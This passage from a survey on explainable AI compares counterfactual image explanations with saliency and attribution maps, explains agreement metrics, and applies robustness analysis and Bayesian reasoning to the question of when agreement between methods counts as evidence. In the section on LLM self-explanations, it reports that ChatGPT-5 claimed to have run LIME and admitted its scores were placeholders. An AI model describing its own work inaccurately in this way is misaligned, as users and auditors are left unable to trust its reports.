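If P(z) = 2 and w·v = −0.5, the edit needs a step of 4 to reach the approximate boundary. The program always moves to the most extreme value that this component takes in a set of real pictures. If that value is only 3 units away, the edit doesn't cross the boundary. An earlier version, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), had no such limit and moved far enough to reverse the score, in this case from 2 to −2. For a direction that the classifier barely uses, say w·v = −0.01, this would take a step of 400. A flip after such a large step would reveal very little about how the classifier treats real pictures.

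On the images of squares, the newer method generates about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. But it flips fewer outputs on these images, and its explanations are only as readable as the directions in the dictionary.

### True and false counterfactuals

The two altered faces in the smile classifier example were a true counterfactual, in which the real class changes along with the network's answer, and a false one, in which only the answer changes. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives another true counterfactual, an altered picture of an ovarian follicle. The picture lacks the granulosa cells, whose layers mark a growing follicle, so an expert would now also call the follicle dormant.

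Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a false counterfactual. They trained a classifier of blond hair on photographs that included very few blond men. When a program altered pictures of blond women until the classifier answered "not blond", some of the results were blond men. The hair was still blond, so the new answer was wrong, and the change to the picture showed that the classifier was using the person's sex.

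Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, distinguish changing a classifier's decision from changing the true class probabilities. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls a counterfactual truthful if its new label is correct. Generated molecules are rarely in any dataset, so checking this requires an oracle that can label new molecules, which few tasks have.

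A true counterfactual shows that the intended feature changed along with the classifier's answer, but it doesn't show whether a shortcut changed too. Suppose a counterfactual darkens a woman's blond hair and also makes her face more masculine. It counts as true because the hair is no longer blond, but the answer may have changed mainly because of the face. A false counterfactual is more informative about shortcuts, because the answer changed while the real class stayed the same.

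### What the generator adds and leaves out

Mixed changes like this are common. Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that a method with only one direction of change per classifier altered hair colour, sex and makeup together. One reason is that a classifier trained on correlated features often uses several of them. A generator trained on the same photographs can make the problem worse if it has learned that blond hair and makeup go together. In Freiesleben's example of a loan application, if the alternative applicant differs in sex as well as in the features that matter, sex will appear to be a cause even if the model ignores it. Such a counterfactual shows that the whole set of changes is enough to flip the decision, but not that any one of them is necessary.

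Changing one feature at a time avoids this but can miss features that the classifier uses. When a classifier relies about equally on hair colour and sex, changing only one leaves the other as evidence for the original class. Bender and colleagues report that the outcome is then close to a coin toss.

A generator also can't change features it can't reproduce. When Cohen and colleagues made the compressed representation too small, their autoencoder lost fine structures such as ribs. When they made it large, the changes became spotty and no longer clearly altered the appearance of the disease. An autoencoder trained on faces without watermarks might omit a watermark from every face it generates. The method compares the counterfactual with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original photograph, not with the photograph itself, so the watermark would be missing from both images. The difference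 map would then be blank where the watermark had been, even if the classifier relied heavily on it.

A realistic picture can hide what the classifier is sensitive to. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods of turning a handwritten 9 into a 7 for the same classifier. The first, a plain search over pixels, produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second produced something like an adversarial example. The third, which searched through an autoencoder, produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier was highly confident in all three, so its output could not be used to tell which picture best described its behaviour. The convincing 7 partly reflects what the autoencoder has learned about sevens, and a classifier that recognised sevens in an odd way might have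 received much the same picture.

This matters less if the classifier will only be used on realistic images, because sensitivity to unrealistic changes will rarely affect its decisions. It is a bigger problem when explanations are used to infer how the classifier reasons, since the generator favours changes that people expect to see. Altmeyer and colleagues propose a search that uses no separate generator and is guided instead by what the classifier has learned about the target class. Its counterfactuals can look realistic only to the extent that the classifier has learned a realistic version of that class.

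Convincing counterfactual images don't necessarily help people notice a model's mistakes. Two radiologists judged 240 X-ray predictions, half of them wrong, using ordinary saliency maps and Cohen and colleagues' counterfactual videos. The videos raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale but did not lower their confidence in wrong ones.

### Other routes and other models

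A single counterfactual shows one way to flip the output, and there may be others. For one smiling face, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer found two: heavy makeup over the smile, and a black outline around the face that left the smile untouched. An auditor who saw only the first might have concluded that the network relied on the mouth.

The lock helps find such alternatives by keeping changes apart in space. According to Bender, Kunz and colleagues, it fails when features overlap, for instance when one covers the whole picture. Saliency maps also work poorly for such features, which include a reddish tint or the size of a follicle. A failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists. Even for ordinary smile classification, the method found no counterfactual for 19% of the faces.

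Surrogates add another source of error, because the model that guides the search is not the model under examination. Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured this error for a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats and had learned a planted shortcut, the jet of water. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped the prediction of a linear approximation 444 times. When the edited images were generated, the real classifier changed its answer in 109 cases, and in 92 of those a further check confirmed that the intended component had moved. Another direction, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", would have ranked second in importance by the approximation alone, with 309 flips, but only 4 of those passed both checks.

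The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer tests the original classifier at every step, so it avoids reporting counterfactuals that change only its surrogate's prediction. But the surrogate still guides the search. If smoothing has removed the original classifier's response to a small, sharp feature, the surrogate won't guide the search toward changing that feature.

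## How agreement is measured and how much of it is found

A saliency heatmap gives every pixel a score, while a counterfactual explanation is another image. Researchers therefore have to convert the counterfactual into pixel scores before they can check whether the two explanations identify the same feature.

### From an edited picture to a set of scores

The simplest conversion subtracts the counterfactual from the original pixel by pixel and takes the absolute value, |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Delzer and Bender print this difference image beside each altered face. It shows where the picture changed, but as *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out, it doesn't show which changes influenced the output. Suppose the smile classifier's score is m + w, the smile plus the watermark, and a generator lowers m by 0.3 but also darkens the background by 0.6. The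 background would be the brightest part of the difference image even though the score doesn't depend on it.

An attribution method can separate the two changes if it uses the counterfactual as its baseline, as *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes. Integrated gradients would then assign 0.3 to the mouth and 0 to the background. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) applies a related idea to a handwritten 1 and a counterfactual that the network classifies as a 7. It divides the change in output among the 109 pixels that differ, then copies those pixels into the 1 in order of importance and records how the probability of a 7 rises.

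A saliency map made by integrated gradients with the counterfactual image as the baseline is poorly suited to testing agreement. Integrated gradients assign zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, so the map can be bright only where the counterfactual differs from the original image, which guarantees some agreement.

Another conversion identifies the concept that changed. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use a separate collection of image descriptions to score how much each described attribute differs between the original and the counterfactual. This works better for features that have no fixed location, but it can't score attributes missing from the descriptions. For example, it would miss a stronger watermark if no description mentioned watermarks.

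The heatmap then has to be expressed in the same concepts, usually by combining the scores within each region. If a mouth covers 500 pixels with an average score of 0.01 and the background covers 30,000 pixels with an average of 0.0005, the mouth has the higher average but the background has the higher total (15 against 5). Both measures are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the heatmap agrees with a counterfactual that changed the mouth.

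When the inputs are named features, a single counterfactual shows which ones to change but doesn't rank them, as *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes. Researchers can get a ranking by generating many counterfactuals for the same input and counting how often each feature changes. The same paper derives conditions under which these frequencies are equivalent to a form of Shapley values.

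### One pair of explanations, many scores

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would call a disagreement between two attribution methods. Twenty-one said different sets of top features. Many also mentioned differences in the direction of influence (19), the order of the top features (18) or the order of particular features they cared about (16). All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable across methods, since LIME's are coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's add up to a probability.

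Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let T_A and T_B be the k features with the largest absolute scores in explanations A and B, and n the number of features compared.

- Feature agreement is |T_A ∩ T_B| / k.
- Sign agreement is the number of features that are in both sets and have the same sign in both explanations, divided by k.
- Rank agreement is the number of features that are in both sets and hold the same position in both, divided by k. Signed rank agreement also requires the same sign.
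- Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

For images, researchers often apply a threshold to each map and compare the regions that remain, R_A and R_B. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) uses the two usual formulas. Intersection over union is |R_A ∩ R_B| / |R_A ∪ R_B|, and the Dice index is 2|R_A ∩ R_B| / (|R_A| + |R_B|).

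An example with a smiling face divided into six regions of equal size shows how these measures behave. In the heatmap, a positive score means the region counts towards "smiling". The counterfactual changes the output to "not smiling". Its score for a region is how much the edit changed that region, positive if the edit weakened what was there and negative if the edit strengthened it.

| Region | Heatmap | Counterfactual |
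|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Watermark | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Cheeks | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Eyes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hair | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Background | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With k = 2 and ranks based on absolute size, this pair gets the following results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Intersection over union (threshold at half the maximum) | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union (threshold at 5% of the maximum) | 0.33 |
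| Feature agreement | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | 0.00 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.37 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.53 |

A researcher could report a perfect match by using feature agreement, or no match by using rank agreement. The most important conflict is over the watermark, which made "smiling" more likely according to the heatmap but which the edit strengthened while changing the prediction to "not smiling". Only the sign-based measures detect this conflict, and even they would miss it if the difference image used absolute values, which discard the sign. Spearman's correlation is low mostly because of the four regions that hardly matter, which contribute 20 of the 22 points in Σdᵢ².

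The measures also have different chance levels. For two random rankings, the expected rank correlation is 0 and the expected pairwise rank agreement is 0.5. The expected feature agreement is k/n, which is 0.33 here and would be 1 if the top k included all six regions. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean fairly good agreement on one measure and only chance-level agreement on another.

Overlap scores can also be low simply because the two explanations differ in resolution. Suppose Grad-CAM marks a 32 × 32 pixel square over the mouth and the counterfactual changes only 256 lip pixels inside it. Intersection over union is 256/1,024, or 0.25, although both explanations point to the mouth.

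### Rank or linear correlation

The data scientists were reluctant to compare raw scores, which is an argument for comparing ranks. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, object that ranks give too much weight to features that barely matter. Their example is a seven-word sentence about a film, in which "great" is the decisive word. One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores from 0.01 to 0.06. Another method gives "great" 0.80 and the other six words the same small scores in reverse order.

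Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the number of pairs the two methods put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For this sentence it is −0.43, so the methods disagree on the order of more pairs than they agree on. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. It is 0.99 here, which indicates almost perfect agreement.

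Jukić and colleagues compared saliency methods on four text datasets and two language classifiers. Pearson's r was higher than Kendall's τ except where both were 1, and they regard the higher values as the better estimate of agreement. But the two measures have different scales, so a higher value isn't necessarily more accurate. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, τ would equal (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.64 would correspond to a τ of 0.44.

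That is close to one of their own results. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, they compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, which measures each neuron's activation against its activation for a baseline input, and found an r of 0.64 and a τ of 0.43. The difference in scale between r and τ could account for that whole gap. On IMDb film reviews, the same comparison gave 0.60 and 0.28, where the formula predicts a τ of 0.41. The larger gap fits their argument, since long reviews contain many words with small scores that can easily change places in the ranking. The formula is only a rough guide, because saliency scores aren't normally distributed.

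The choice of correlation measure doesn't always change the result. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found that rank correlations between explanations of a language classifier were low, and they reported similar results with Pearson's r.

Pearson's r can also depend on a single extreme score. In the sentence about the film, the word "great" produces all of the agreement, and without it r would fall from 0.99 to −1. Similarly, two maps that share a very bright mouth will correlate strongly whether or not they agree about a fainter watermark, so r is a poor measure of whether a shortcut contributes alongside the intended feature. It is also sensitive to how the scores are prepared. For the six regions of the face, r is 0.96 with absolute values and 0.01 with signed values.

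*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) compares SHAP with a newer alternative using rank-biased overlap, which is based only on the order of the features and gives most weight to the top of the list.

### How far attribution methods agree with one another

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often encountered some form of disagreement between methods. The interviews covered LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods, so the 84% figure does not measure how often attributions conflict with counterfactuals.

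Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but it compared the top five features out of seven, so any two sets had to share at least three, and random sets would average 0.71.

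Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement between these two groups was poor. The split follows from the formulas, because only the second group multiplies by the input or its distance from a baseline.

Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features. It was greater for German Credit, a dataset with 20 features per loan applicant, and greater still for news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods on the news articles, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same rank in both explanations.

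On photographs, agreement ranged from near-perfect to none. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units explains the difference. It probably contributes, but the two pairs also use different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both cover superpixels and fit a linear model, so they may agree partly because they work in similar ways.

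*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a text classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Integrated gradients and SHAP gave the same direction of influence for only 11 of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked highest, and the rank correlation was 0.36. Yet both methods highlighted the same broad kinds of evidence, including vocabulary related to the picture and transcription artefacts, so an auditor asking whether the classifier uses such artefacts would get the same answer from both.

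Grouping features can also raise agreement simply by leaving fewer of them to rank. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, added up word scores by sentence and found less disagreement between attribution methods when they explained an article in segments instead of as a whole. A segment has fewer sentences than the full article, which by itself makes two methods more likely to select the same ones.

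SHAP estimates depend on random samples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated runs can rank different features first. With enough samples, the scores from different runs almost never differed by more than a set threshold, but the rankings could still differ. A low rank correlation between two methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how consistent each method's rankings are across runs.

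In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who use explanation methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Attributions against counterfactuals

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared the two families directly in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They used LIME and SHAP to produce attributions. They generated counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' search, restarted from random points, and with DiCE, which looks for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from each other. Their models predicted income, loan repayment, credit risk and hospital admission from tables of data. Each column in a table is a feature, which avoids the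 difficulties of converting an edited photograph into feature scores. A feature's counterfactual score was the share of counterfactuals that changed it.

They also used counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. To measure whether a feature was necessary, they allowed the search to change only that feature and recorded how many of the requested counterfactuals it found:

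Necessity = distinct valid counterfactuals found / counterfactuals requested

To measure whether the feature was sufficient, they fixed it and let everything else vary:

Sufficiency = success rate with all features free − success rate with this feature fixed

If the search always finds a counterfactual when it can change any feature, but finds one only 85% of the time when the loan grade is fixed, the grade has a sufficiency of 0.15. If the search never found one with the grade fixed, the sufficiency would be 1.

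They ran these tests on 200 inputs per dataset and requested up to eight counterfactuals for each. On German Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the other features together almost always produced enough counterfactuals. Sufficiency was close to 0 for both German Credit and Adult-Income, a dataset about earnings, because the search succeeded just as often when a top feature was held fixed. Still, higher-ranked features were usually more necessary than those just below them.

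These results are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they may seem. They compare one feature with all those outside the top three, of which German Credit has 17. The necessity measure also counts distinct counterfactuals, so it penalises features with few possible values. In LendingClub, a dataset of loans, the dominant feature is a grade with seven levels. Changing the grade alone almost always flipped the prediction when the search had to find only one counterfactual. But the grade has only six other levels, so its necessity can't exceed 75% when the search has to find eight, however heavily the model relies on it.

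The sufficiency measure also depends on the method used to search for counterfactuals. On LendingClub, the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE but was higher with Wachter's method. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the higher value to Wachter's method often failing to find several distinct counterfactuals, not to the grade having more influence.

To compare the rankings, they averaged each feature's scores over the 200 inputs and calculated Pearson correlations between methods:

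| Dataset | Features | LIME with SHAP | DiCE with LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 8 | Strong | Strong |
| Adult-Income | 8 | Strong | Weaker as the number of counterfactuals grows |
| German Credit | 20 | Weaker | Below 0.25, sometimes negative |
| Hospital admission | 222 | Almost zero | Closer to LIME; none with SHAP for six or eight counterfactuals |

The strong agreement on LendingClub came from the loan grade, which every method ranked highly. On German Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. Methods of the same type also disagreed. The two counterfactual methods agreed less with each other than Wachter's method did with LIME and SHAP, and the two attribution methods barely agreed when there were 222 features.

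Averaging over 200 inputs also hides disagreement. For individual inputs, two methods' ranks for the same feature often differed significantly, even for LIME and SHAP on datasets where their averages matched well. People who infer valid reasoning from agreement usually start with one heatmap and one counterfactual for the same picture, so the individual comparison is more relevant.

For the hospital model, the choice of method could change the conclusion of an audit. The highest-ranked features were triage measurements under DiCE, patients' complaints under LIME, and demographic details under SHAP. An auditor who used only LIME might have concluded that race and gender hardly mattered, while the DiCE and SHAP results gave reason to investigate.

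### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies measure agreement between attributions and counterfactuals for the same model and input. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) do so in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* They asked three language models to decide whether two database records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing, to give a score for each feature, and to write an altered pair of records that would reverse the answer. Both explanations are self-explanations, meaning that the models wrote them rather than a separate explanation method producing them.

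If Δ is the set of features that the counterfactual changed and s(f) the attribution score of feature f, their main measure is the share of the total score that falls on the changed features:

Alignment = Σ_{f ∈ Δ} s(f) / Σ_f s(f)

Another measure, top-k overlap, is the fraction of the changed features that were among the k highest-scoring ones. Averages over ten datasets varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. When each field of a record counted as one feature, average alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 and average top-k overlap from 0.01 to 0.45. When each word counted as one feature, average alignment ranged from 0.03 to 0.25 and average top-k overlap from 0.00 to 0.05.

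The alignment formula doesn't penalize a counterfactual for changing too much. A counterfactual that altered every field would score a perfect 1, as would the edited face in the six-region example, where every region changed a little. The score also doesn't depend on whether the counterfactual reverses the model's answer. When Teofili and colleagues gave the altered records back to the models, only 63% to 81% of the field-level changes reversed it.

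Separate explanation methods showed better alignment than the self-explanations, but some of that alignment results from how the methods are designed. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records into the original until the answer flips, and derives both the attribution scores and the counterfactuals from the same trials. A hybrid method, which raised alignment further, restricts CERTA's trials to a short list of features that the language model had already rated as important.

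The self-explanations may also share a source. When asked how they had constructed their counterfactuals, Claude-4.6-Sonnet and ChatGPT-5 both wrote that they had started from the features they had scored highly. If so, the counterfactuals were not independent of the attributions. But these descriptions are weak evidence of what the models did, because ChatGPT-5 also often wrote that it had run LIME and sometimes that its scores were placeholders.

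*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how far the counterfactual changes overlap with words that people marked as reasons for the answer. This overlap measures plausibility, not agreement between explanation methods.

Direct measurements are even scarcer for images. Delzer and Bender's 2026 study contains heatmaps and counterfactual difference images for the same smile classifier, but no score for how well they match. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* compares counterfactual changes to medical images with reference masks. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (2023), which studied cracks in concrete, scored a counterfactual difference image and a Grad-CAM map against cracks that people had outlined, not against each other. The difference image matched the outlines much better.

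Scores against a common mask don't measure how well two maps match each other. If one map covers exactly the left half of a crack and the other exactly the right half, each has an intersection over union of 0.5 with the crack's mask and 0 with the other map.

Any such measurement would also depend on which counterfactual the researchers chose. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that different methods, and even the same method, can return very different valid counterfactuals for one input. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer found two counterfactuals for one smiling face, one with makeup over the smile and one with a black outline around the face. A heatmap highlighting the mouth would agree with the first but not the second.

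## When agreement counts as evidence

A high agreement score is evidence about a network only if the two explanation methods would probably have disagreed had the network relied on something else. Philosophers of science have discussed this kind of inference, called robustness analysis, since the 1960s. The idea is that if methods with different sources of error give the same result, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

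### Robustness analysis

The term "robust theorem" comes from population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured parameters. Any usable model therefore has to simplify, and its results may come from the simplifications instead of the biology. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, then "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and Levins calls the shared result a robust theorem.

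In one of Levins's examples, three models all supported the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. The first model allowed only two environments and gave every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. The second allowed a continuum of environments and fixed only the area under the curve. The third specified a gene with two variants.

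By contrast, the claim that species with a higher rate of increase have smaller average populations depends on the growth equation. It can follow from the standard equation dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r the rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. But Levins points out that subtracting a term px, for deaths from outside predators, can reverse the result. The population then stops growing at x = K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

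Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurements and experiments and described four steps: analyse several independent ways of reaching a result, look for what stays the same across them, find the conditions under which it stays the same, and explain the cases where it doesn't. Computing an agreement score covers only the first two steps.

Wimsatt also expressed the argument mathematically. If each step of a derivation fails with probability p₀, a chain of m steps succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ. If m independent derivations lead to the same conclusion, they all fail with probability p₀ᵐ. With p₀ = 0.1, a chain of ten steps fails about 65% of the time, while three independent derivations all fail 0.1% of the time.

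The second calculation assumes independence, and that assumption can easily be wrong. Wimsatt's main example is group selection, which is evolution through differences in the success of whole groups. Almost all of twelve mathematical models predicted that it would rarely matter. Then Wade bred flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm opposing individual selection. When he re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each worked against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so models can share a bias even when the people who built them don't share an opinion. Wade's experiment exposed the error, whereas another model with the same assumptions would only have added to the agreement.

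*Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that a result that survives changes to one assumption doesn't depend on that assumption, but can still be false because of another that all the models share. Some critics reject robustness analysis more broadly. Orzack and Sober concluded in 1993 that the idea of robustness lacks a proper definition, as Bycroft (2010) recounts in *Going Outside the Model*. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen report that others expect closer inspection to show that any robustness is illusory as evidence. That seems too pessimistic for explanation methods, because researchers can train networks with and without reliance on a planted shortcut and count how often two methods are wrong together. Population biologists usually can't do this for their models.

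### What a second explanation adds

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a network relies on some region R of a picture. A saliency method marks R with probability 0.8 if the network relies on it and 0.3 if it doesn't. These numbers are only illustrative. If the method marks R, Bayes' rule gives

P(reliance | marked) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

A counterfactual method with the same error rates then also changes R. How much this adds depends on how often both methods would point to R in each case:

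| Relation between the methods | Both point to R, if the network relies on it | Both point to R, if it doesn't | Probability of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Second copies first half the time | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0.79 |
| Second always copies first | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Never miss R together, always mark it wrongly together | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Even partial copying makes agreement weaker evidence. If the second method copies the first half the time and otherwise works independently, both point to R with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 when the network relies on R, and 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195 when it doesn't. The second explanation then raises the probability that the network relies on R by 6 percentage points, instead of the 15 it would add if the methods were fully independent.

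In the last row, two agreeing explanations are weaker evidence than one alone. When the network relies on R, each method still misses it 20% of the time, but they never miss it on the same picture, so both find it in only 60% of cases. When the network doesn't rely on R, whenever one method wrongly reports it, the other does too. An auditor can't rule this out from each method's error rate alone, because those rates don't determine how often the errors coincide.

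Even when two methods work differently, their errors may not be independent. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* distinguishes ontic independence, where lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, from probabilistic independence, and argues that ontic independence isn't enough to justify a robustness argument. In the small smile network, for example, the gradient and occlusion work in different ways, but saturation caused both to give the smile and the watermark a misleading score of 0.

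The false-positive rate matters as much as independence. If each method marked R 80% of the time whether or not the network relied on it, the probability that the network relied on R would stay at 0.5 however many methods agreed. The saliency methods that Clark and colleagues tested came close to this, marking the watermark almost regardless of training.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. If an auditor began with a probability of only 0.1 that the network used R, agreement between two independent explanations would raise it to 0.44, so reliance on R would still be less likely than not.

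### Agreement by algebra

Some pairs of methods can't disagree. For example, a model might compute the score f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and give a positive label when the score is above 0. At x = (0.1, 3), the score is 3.3. The gradient is w = (3, 1) at every input.

The nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance is the closest point on the decision boundary, the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 0. (A tiny step beyond it flips the label.) The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, which here is the direction of w. The required change is therefore

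δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) w = −(3.3 / 10) × (3, 1) = (−0.99, −0.33)

The counterfactual changes x₁ three times as much as x₂, the same ratio as in the gradient. The counterfactual change is proportional to the gradient for every input and every linear model, so in the table's terms the second method always copies the first, and a researcher could predict perfect agreement without computing either explanation.

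Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero multiply each weight by its input, which gives (3 × 0.1, 1 × 3) = (0.3, 3) and reverses the gradient's ranking. Both rankings are correct because the gradient gives the score's sensitivity to each input, while integrated gradients give each input's share of the total of 3.3.

The gradient and the counterfactual also both depend on the units of the inputs, which are arbitrary. Suppose someone records x₂ in units ten times as large. Its value becomes 0.3 and its weight 10, and the model's predictions stay the same. But the gradient is now (3, 10), and the nearest counterfactual changes the inputs by (−0.09, −0.30). Both explanations now rank the second input first, so they still agree perfectly, but on the opposite ranking from before. Integrated gradients still give (0.3, 3).

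Image classifiers aren't linear, but many counterfactual searches follow the network's gradient, so some of this dependence remains. It is easiest to see in the method of Cohen and colleagues, which takes one gradient step in the compressed representation z of an autoencoder with decoder D. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of the redrawn picture, and J the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. By the chain rule, the step in z is λJᵀg. For a small λ, the picture therefore changes by approximately

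x′_λ − x′₀ ≈ λ J Jᵀ g

The vector g is an ordinary gradient map. The matrix JJᵀ suppresses changes that the decoder can't draw and amplifies those it draws easily. If the resulting counterfactual matches a gradient map of the same redrawn picture, the match mainly shows that the decoder preserved the gradient's pattern. Comparing the counterfactual with an occlusion map would be a harder test, although saturation can still affect both.

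Even a counterfactual that follows the gradient shows the network's actual output for the changed picture, which a gradient map does not. If that output flips, the visible change and any invisible ones were together enough to flip it, whatever the heatmap marks. Much of the evidence people credit to agreement may come from this flip.

### Criteria for trustworthy explanations

Schuster and Boge adapt robustness analysis to explanations of neural networks. They require different methods to agree with one another, but also require each method to pass two tests by itself. Let z be an input together with the network's output for it, A(z) and B(z) the explanations from two methods, and φ a conversion that makes B's explanation comparable with A's. Let d measure the distance between explanations and d′ the distance between input-output pairs. In slightly simplified notation, the criteria are:

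- Agreement on the same case: d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε.
- Difference on different cases: if d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(A(z₁), φ(B(z₂))) > ε.
- Stability of each method: if d′(z₁, z₂) < α, then d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) < δ.
- Sensitivity of each method: if d′(z₁, z₂) > β, then d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) > η.

The Greek letters other than φ are context-dependent tolerances. The same criteria apply to whole networks if f₁ and f₂ replace z₁ and z₂. Schuster and Boge recommend first testing methods for stability and sensitivity, then comparing only those that pass.

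Agreement and stability aren't enough, because two programs that always mark the centre of a picture would agree on every picture and never vary their explanations. The criteria that require different explanations for different cases exclude such programs. In the probability example, these criteria would help keep the false-positive rate below 0.8, the level at which agreement carries no information.

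Published methods fail several of the criteria. Schuster and Boge consider some saliency maps unstable because a constant shift in the input changes them. For a failure of sensitivity, they cite an example from Rudin in which very similar maps explain two radically different predictions. They also take the randomisation test as evidence that most saliency maps are insensitive to the network, although some methods passed it. Counterfactual methods can also be unstable. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, some searches can reach different solutions depending on where they start, which makes their explanations open to manipulation.

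Requiring different explanations for different pictures can mean rejecting correct explanations when a network uses a shortcut. If the smile classifier labels a grinning man and a frowning woman "smiling" because both pictures have strong watermarks, the watermark is the correct explanation for both. But the pictures are very different, so the criterion would count the matching explanations as a failure. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, either by tolerating a small proportion of matching explanations or by specifying in advance where explanations should match. For a network that relies heavily on one shortcut, the proportion wouldn't be small, and specifying the exceptions would require already knowing what the network uses.

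Comparing networks avoids this problem. If one network has learned to exploit the watermark and another hasn't, their explanations should differ at the watermark. Clark and colleagues in effect ran this comparison, and the saliency methods did badly.

Even methods that satisfy all four criteria can be wrong. Suppose two accurate methods use the same plotting program, which mirrors every map from left to right. A watermark in the lower right corner appears as a bright patch in the lower left. The maps still agree, stay stable and vary from case to case, because mirroring them all doesn't change the distances between them. No criterion that only compares explanations with one another can detect the error.

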